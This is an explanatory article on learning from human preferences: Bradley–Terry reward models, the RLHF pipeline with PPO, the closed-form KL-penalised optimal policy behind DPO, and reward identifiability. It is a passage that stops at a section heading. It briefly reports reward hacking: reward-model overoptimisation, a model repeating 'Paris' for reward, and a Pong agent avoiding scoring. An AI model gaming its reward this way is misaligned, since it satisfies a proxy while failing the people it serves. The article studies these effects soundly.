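# Are reward models and reinforcement learning needed to learn from human preferences?

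## Learning from comparisons and the two-stage method (2017–2022)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. A language model is first trained on internet text, which only teaches it how such text tends to continue, and a likely continuation is often not a helpful answer. In RLHF, people read several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked.

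The usual version has two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores agree with people's choices. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple classification loss on the same comparisons could replace both stages. Researchers have argued ever since over whether this method, DPO, gives the same result in practice. Much of that argument depends on details of the older method.

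### Why people compare answers

The two-stage method first worked at the scale of modern neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train agents on tasks that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Their best-known example is a simulated hopping robot that does backflips. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can judge, so they fitted a network to a small number of human judgements and used it to supply the reward for everything else. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human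 time.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. When the 2017 team tested the two, comparisons did much better than scores on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently ahead on Atari. But the scores in that test were exact totals from the simulator, so the result shows only that comparisons can be easier for a network to fit. The claim that people are bad at scoring rests on the researchers' experience with their labellers.

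Comparisons are noisy too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that two labellers comparing the same two summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Policies, rewards and the distance between policies

Here, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. The *policy* $\pi(y|x)$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *reward function* $r(x,y)$ assigns a single number to each answer to a prompt. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

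Developers want the policy to improve without wandering too far from the reference policy, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y|x)\,\big(\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference does, taken over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Abandoning answers that the reference gives increases the divergence fairly little, while giving answers that the reference would almost never give increases it greatly.

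### From choices to a reward

A reward is a number and a choice is not, so something has to connect them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

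To fit a reward model, developers take each comparison, call the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and minimise the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the loss used in ordinary logistic regression. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the model's reward for the chosen answer is 1 higher than its reward for the other answer, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

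The formula is based on the strong assumption that one number per answer accounts for every choice a person makes, and that people almost never make mistakes when the gap between the numbers is large. Christiano and colleagues relaxed the second part by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the choice.

### The pipeline for language models

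Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage of fiction. With only 5,000 choices, the trained model beat the original in human comparisons 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when the aim was vivid description. The method worked less well for summarising. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check on accuracy.

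Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarising posts on the forum site Reddit, with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The team could not afford an equally expensive set of high-quality human summaries to train on, so the result does not show whether labelling time is better used for comparing summaries or writing them.

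The recipe reached its standard form with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained at OpenAI on requests of all kinds:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: labellers wrote model answers to some of about 13,000 prompts (the training set), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The result served as both starting point and reference policy.
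2. Reward modelling: for about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the pairs with the loss above.
3. Reinforcement learning: the model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score.

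The name "two-stage" refers to the last two steps, since almost every method starts from a fine-tuned model. In the final step the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight (0.02 for InstructGPT). Stiennon and colleagues use it to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty too far, the reward model's scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, a failure known as overoptimisation. The objective also has an exact solution in theory, which DPO later used.

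Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That comparison combines the benefits of all three steps. In a cleaner comparison, between the largest InstructGPT and a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

### What PPO does, and what it costs

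The objective is an average over every answer the policy might give, and there are too many to compute it directly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of the 24-token length that Ziegler and colleagues used. Backpropagation also can't carry gradients from the reward back through the text, because picking a token is a discrete step. The solution to both problems is to sample some answers, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

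All three language-model projects did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had designed for robots and games. Each round starts with a batch of answers from the current policy. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. The difference between what happened and what the value function predicted is the *advantage* $A_t$ of the token at step $t$. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, by maximising the average of

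$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was drawn. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the setting for InstructGPT, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. Clipping matters because a batch provides little information about a policy very different from the one that produced it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy scored at 0 and the best run at 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. After the update, PPO discards the batch and samples a new one.

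Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from the reference policy after all rounds.

This training requires four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value function the same size, and the reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and value function at 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, to save computation and because larger reward models trained unstably.

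A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws $N$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of $N$ up to 2,048, and give the KL divergence from the original model as $\log N-(N-1)/N$. That comes to about 1.8 for $N=16$ and only 6.6 for $N=2{,}048$. When best-of-N and PPO summaries had the same average reward, labellers rated them about equally, although PPO had moved further from the original model. The drawback of best-of-N is that the system must generate $N$ samples for every answer for as long as it is in use.

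### Three separate choices

InstructGPT fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, samples fresh answers from the policy as it changes during training, and updates the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its 73% win rate over supervised fine-tuning came from using all three together. DPO in its original form does none of them, because it trains the policy on a fixed collection of answer pairs. Arguments about "reinforcement learning versus DPO" often cover all three differences at once, so if one method beats the other, any of the three could be the cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, introduces DPO as a way to avoid reward models and reinforcement learning, then reports that well-tuned PPO can beat it "especially when on-policy exploration matters", which is a point about sampling fresh answers.

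Other methods make these choices separately. *RAFT* (2023) keeps the reward model and the fresh answers but drops reinforcement learning. The reward model ranks newly sampled answers, and the policy learns to imitate the top ones by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In effect, this repeatedly trains the policy towards its own best-of-N output.

Direct-RLAIF, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), keeps reinforcement learning but drops the fitted reward model. An off-the-shelf language model, not trained on comparisons for this purpose, rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the rating is the reward. The method did better than a version that first fitted a reward model to the same kind of AI judgements. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), says the method avoids staleness, in which a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers becomes less reliable as the policy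 changes.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, which keeps only one part of reinforcement learning, the sampling of new answers during training. The current policy writes two answers, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy.

| Method | Fits a reward model | Samples fresh answers | Uses a reinforcement learning algorithm |
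|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on top-ranked samples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct-RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online AI feedback | No | Yes | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |

During PPO training, the reward model keeps scoring new answers, but it may have learned only from comparisons that people made before that training began. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found no benefit from collecting new human labels during training when the goal was a style of writing. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, labellers preferred the policy trained with new labels 71% of the time. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

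## The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty

Two-stage RLHF searches for the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty by sampling answers and adjusting. A short formula gives that policy exactly, for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

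The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they add to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is the partition function. The formula is much older than language models, and DPO depends on it.

### The derivation

The training objective is an average over prompts. If the policy can be any distribution at all, its answers to one prompt put no limits on its answers to another, so it is enough to find the best distribution for a single prompt $x$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the objective at that prompt:

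$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Both sums have the same weights $\pi(y|x)$, so they combine into one, with $-\beta$ as a common factor:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

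$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the denominators add up to $Z(x)$ and not to one. By the definition of $\pi^*$, each denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y|x)$. Substituting that and pulling out the constant $\log Z(x)$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is whichever one makes the divergence smallest. Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It follows from the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$:

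$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}-1\right)\;\le\;0$$

So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this proof in an appendix to the DPO paper. The identity also shows that any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This divergence is from the optimal policy, whereas the one in the penalty is from the policy where training starts.

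### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and $\beta=1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| exp(reward/β) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 0.5 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

The fourth row adds up to $Z\approx2.793$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the last row. The optimum value should be $\log 2.793\approx1.027$. This matches the direct calculation, in which the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 from the reference policy, a difference of 1.027.

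The unchanged reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C has an expected reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log 5\approx1.609$, so it scores 0.391, which is worse than the reference policy.

Answer B becomes slightly less likely, although its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. The ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\exp\big((r-\beta\log Z)/\beta\big)$, so an answer becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.027 here. The partition function $Z$ cancels when we compare two answers' probabilities. The reference policy gives C 0.4 times the probability of A. Because C's reward is 2 higher, the optimal policy gives C $0.4\times e^2\approx2.96$ times the probability of A.

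Changing $\beta$ changes how strongly rewards count against the reference probabilities:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

As $\beta$ grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward answer. If two answers tie for the highest reward, they share that probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

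### What the formula assumes

The derivation allowed $\pi$ to be any distribution over answers. A real network has a fixed number of weights, shared across all prompts, and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. The identity still implies that the best policy the network can represent for a given prompt is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, but in general no simple formula describes that policy.

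The formula also describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, and an actual training run may stop far short of it. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. If so, the trained policy depends more on when training stops than on the optimum the formula describes.

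Finally, the reference policy must give some probability to every answer that matters. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)=0$, then $\pi^*(y|x)=0$ however high the reward. Language models technically meet this condition, since they normally give every text a positive probability. But with $\beta=1$, an answer with reference probability $10^{-20}$ needs a reward about 46 higher than that of a common answer before the optimal policy gives it a comparable probability.

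The formula also requires $Z(x)$ to be finite, a technical condition that *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) states explicitly. Any upper limit on the reward guarantees this.

### Where the formula came from

The formula began in nineteenth-century physics. A system kept at constant temperature settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is its average energy minus temperature times entropy. *Gibbs variational principles and Boltzmann irreversible theorem* (2026) explains that Gibbs restated this in terms of probability distributions, so that the equilibrium distribution is the one with the lowest free energy. If energy is negative reward, temperature is $\beta$, and the reference policy is uniform, then the KL penalty favors higher entropy and the equilibrium distribution is $\pi^*$.

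Mathematicians later stated the result without reference to physics. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces rigorous versions back at least to Kullback's work in information theory and Sanov's work on rare events. Probabilists also call the result the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states it as an exact identity with the same three parts as the one above: an expected value, a divergence from the starting distribution and a divergence from the unique optimum.

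*Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced the formula to control theory. In its setup, a controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and receives a penalty equal to the KL divergence from what the system would do by itself. In an example from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), a controller can bias a fair coin, and heads carries a penalty of 1. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, because removing heads altogether would add too large a divergence penalty. Over many steps, the same substitution turns the central equation of optimal control into a linear one, which standard solvers handle quickly. On a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, Todorov's method approximated shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding the results gave the exact lengths.

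Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the other direction, from behaviour to reward. They used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to infer what the drivers cared about. Many distributions over routes fit such records, so they chose the one with the most entropy to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. Under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the formula with a uniform reference and $\beta=1$. The most likely routes under their model overlapped with the drivers' actual routes for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

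In reinforcement learning, the reference distribution became the data collected so far. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, were concerned that an update which jumps to the best observed action throws away everything else the agent has learned, so they put a fixed limit on the divergence from the data instead of a penalty. The solution has the same exponential form, but the limit now determines the temperature. Performance depended heavily on the reference when they trained a simulated table-tennis robot to choose among ready-made strokes. Starting from a policy that succeeded 24% of the time, the robot sometimes stalled at 39%, but it reached 59% from a better starting policy.

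*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) turned the formula into a training method for neural networks. The method trains the policy to imitate actions from a store of past experience, weighting each action by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage, defined as in PPO. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this would reproduce $\pi^*$. The method leaves out the partition function, which would only change how much each situation counts in training. The weights sometimes became so large that training broke down, so Peng and colleagues capped them.

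By 2023 the formula was common knowledge in the field. Rafailov and colleagues say it is straightforward to show and credit earlier work, including that of Peng and colleagues.

### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the formula shows RLHF to be a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales the result to give a posterior probability. Here the reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

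Korbak and colleagues assume in their proof that rewards are never positive, because a likelihood is a probability and can't exceed one. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward achieves this and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. If the reference policy drafts answers and a judge accepts A with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.135$, B with probability $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ and C always, the accepted answers will be A, B and C in the proportions 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The optimal policy is the distribution of the reference policy's answers, given that the judge accepted them. Korbak and colleagues set $\beta=1$ in their proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the identity derived above to prove the equivalence for any $\beta$.

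To support this reading, they point out that without a penalty, maximising reward puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up repeating the word as often as it could, even though one mention was enough. Korbak and colleagues add that some methods minimise a divergence from a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning, and get comparable results. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental.

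Replies to the blog post disputed this. One commenter wrote that the best action is usually not random, so a model should give the answer that looks best, and developers who want variety should build it into the reward. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical way to keep the policy exploring and give the reward model time to keep up. Another commenter noted that well-tuned PPO can work without the penalty because PPO already limits how fast the policy changes. That weakens the claim that reinforcement learning alone leads to collapse, at least for short training runs.

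Both sides accept the same formula for $\pi^*$ but disagree about whether developers should want $\pi^*$, so the mathematics can't settle the dispute. If the reward is trustworthy, a very small $\beta$ is reasonable and the reference policy matters little, but staying close to the reference is a safeguard when the reward is a flawed proxy. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading also gives little help in choosing $\beta$. Its more lasting contribution may be to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to train a policy that matches the right one.

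Ortega asks when the Bayesian reading is literally true. Korbak and colleagues make it true by inventing an event, the judge's acceptance, whose probability is whatever the reward requires. Ortega sets a stricter test, under which the evidence $z$ must be a real variable in the same probability model that produced the reference policy. The reward then has to satisfy

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)=\log\frac{P(y|x,z)}{P(y|x)}$$

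The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the evidence raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer. Ortega's version also allows for rewards that arrive later. For example, if $z$ is the event that a user approves of the answer, the reward $\beta\log P(z|x,y)$ passes the test. A Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to comparisons between answers, and the fitting procedure does not ensure that $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the probability of a real event. So for ordinary RLHF, the Bayesian reading is a valid way to derive the optimum, but the policy has not necessarily learned from evidence literally. Even when a reward passes the test, the posterior determines it only up to a constant for each prompt.

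### Why reinforcement learning was still necessary

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, and there are far too many texts to add up. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation even when the reward model is already available.

$Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling, but the estimate can be far too low if rare answers dominate the average. Suppose $\beta=1$ and every answer has reward 0, except for one that has reward 20 and a reference probability of one in a million. That answer contributes about 485 to $Z$ and all the others together contribute 1, so the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the probability. A thousand samples from the reference policy would almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of 1 instead of 486. Much smaller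 rewards can cause the same problem when $\beta$ is small, because only $r/\beta$ matters. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward of 0.4 has the same effect, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer that answer to any one of the others only 60% of the time.

Ziebart and colleagues faced a similar sum over routes and couldn't list every route either, but they could still compute the sum because routes merge. Every driver who reaches a given junction has the same roads ahead, so an algorithm can compute the total for that junction once and reuse it. With text, a language model's next token can depend on everything before it, so a total computed for one opening can almost never be reused for another.

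The reward model and the reference policy are enough to compare the probabilities of two finished texts under $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ cancels. Generating a text from $\pi^*$ is harder. A language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability for the next token depends on the rewards of all the texts that could follow. The judge's procedure can still produce exact samples without computing $Z(x)$ if the highest possible reward is known. It accepts 38% of drafts in the three-answer example, but it would need about a million drafts for each answer in the one-in-a-million example.

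Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) met this difficulty in a simpler case in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. They wanted to sample from a geometric mixture of two language models, where a text's probability is proportional to the product of its probabilities under the two models, each raised to a power. This mixture has the same form as $\pi^*$, and both models can score any text quickly. Sampling from it still required training another model with a separate method, and they concluded that the method needed more work. In their main experiments, they sampled answers from the individual models instead.

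Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. Since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy, any change that raises the objective also brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, and the algorithm can find such a change without computing $Z(x)$. It needs only samples from the current policy, their rewards, and their probabilities under the current and reference policies. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the rewards would leave the optimum unchanged but make the updates less noisy, and so make training more stable. PPO's value function has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem of rare answers, however, because the policy can't learn from the reward of the one-in-a-million answer if it never samples that answer.

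DPO gets rid of $Z(x)$ by inverting the formula and comparing two answers to the same prompt, which share the same partition function.

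## What comparisons and policies reveal about a reward

The formula for the optimal policy turns a reward function into a policy. Recovering the reward from the policy is harder, because several rewards can lead to the same policy. Several rewards can also fit the same comparisons. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one candidate. If several candidates would still fit equally well, the reward is only *partially identifiable*, and those candidates form an *equivalence class*.

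The ambiguity is harmless to a developer who only wants a policy, as long as every reward in the class leads to the same policy. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a person cares about. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) focuses mainly on this second use.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. To choose among the candidates, they favoured rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but nothing in the data shows that a reward chosen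 this way is the right one.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had asked which changes to a reward never alter the best behaviour. In their setting an agent moves through a series of states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

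to the reward for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$. This is *potential shaping*. With $\gamma=1$, the additions along a path cancel except at the two ends, which leaves $\Phi$ of the last state minus $\Phi$ of the starting state. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever a path can end, every path from the same start gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Ng and colleagues proved that only potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A bonus for each step towards a goal can change them, for example, because an agent could collect it for ever by stepping back and forth. Potential shaping would subtract the bonus at each step away from the goal.

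If a language model's whole answer counts as one move, the prompt is the starting state and the answer ends the episode. Potential shaping then subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from the reward of every answer to prompt $x$. If each token counts as a move, shaping can also shift reward between tokens, but it still subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from the total reward of every complete answer to $x$.

These results are about agents that maximise reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the optimal policy depends on how much better one answer is than another. Take answers A, B and C from the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta=1$. Without a penalty, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 100) both lead to a policy that always answers C, so nobody could tell from the policy which reward produced it. With the penalty, (0, 1, 2) gives C a probability of 0.53, while (0, 1, 100) leaves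 A and B with a combined probability of about $2\times10^{-43}$. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number can therefore change the optimal policy when there is a penalty.

### One free constant per prompt

If two reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$, they give the same choice probabilities. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so $f(x)$ cancels. Conversely, if two reward functions give the same probabilities for every pair of answers, they must also give the same reward differences, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. So $r'-r$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and can depend only on $x$.

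Under the KL-penalised objective, adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and the partition function by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{f(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,e^{f(x)/\beta}}=\pi^*(y|x)$$

Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal policy, taking logarithms gives $r'(x,y)-r(x,y)=\beta\log Z'(x)-\beta\log Z(x)$, which again depends only on the prompt. (Here $Z'$ is the partition function for $r'$.)

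Comparisons of every pair of responses thus determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants are the only part of the reward that does not affect the optimal policy. Training can therefore go from comparisons to a policy without determining the constants. DPO does so by using one particular reward from each class of rewards that differ only by these constants.

The constants do matter for other uses of a reward model. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the first is not necessarily better. Both get definite scores because one network scores every prompt, but no label compares answers to different prompts. A developer who discards every answer below a fixed score is relying on how the network happened to generalise.

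Absolute judgements can provide information that comparisons don't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer's reward a mean and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine them. Both can be determined from how likely the answer is to meet each of two fixed standards.

The formula for the optimal policy contains the reward only as $r/\beta$, so an observer can learn at most that ratio from a policy, not the scale of the reward. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) with $\beta=1$ and (0, 10, 20) with $\beta=10$ produce the same policy. To recover the ratio, the observer also needs to know the reference policy. With $\beta=1$, someone who saw final probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 and wrongly assumed that the three answers had started out equally likely would infer rewards of (0, 0.49, 1.08).

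Comparisons fix the scale of a reward only because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise. Labellers who are less noisy show the same pattern of choices as labellers whose rewards are further apart.

### Answers that nobody compared

This match between data and policy requires enough comparisons. Labellers don't have to compare every pair, since the reward gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but a chain of comparisons has to connect any two answers. For a finite dataset, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites a stricter classical condition. If an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from any answer to any other. If C wins every time, no arrow leads to C, and the loss keeps falling as C's reward grows without limit.

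The free constant per prompt is an instance of the same problem. Labellers do not compare answers to different prompts, so no chain of comparisons connects those answers.

Now suppose labellers compare A with B as often as anyone likes but never see C. Any reward for C fits the data equally well:

| Reward for A, B, C | Fit to the comparisons | Optimal probability of C (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, −5 | Perfect | 0.001 |
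| 0, 1, 2 | Perfect | 0.53 |
| 0, 1, 3 | Perfect | 0.75 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO both determine reward differences only among answers that the comparisons cover. For any other answer, the reward and therefore the policy depend on how the network generalizes, and two networks trained on the same data may generalize differently.

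### Which data are good enough for which use

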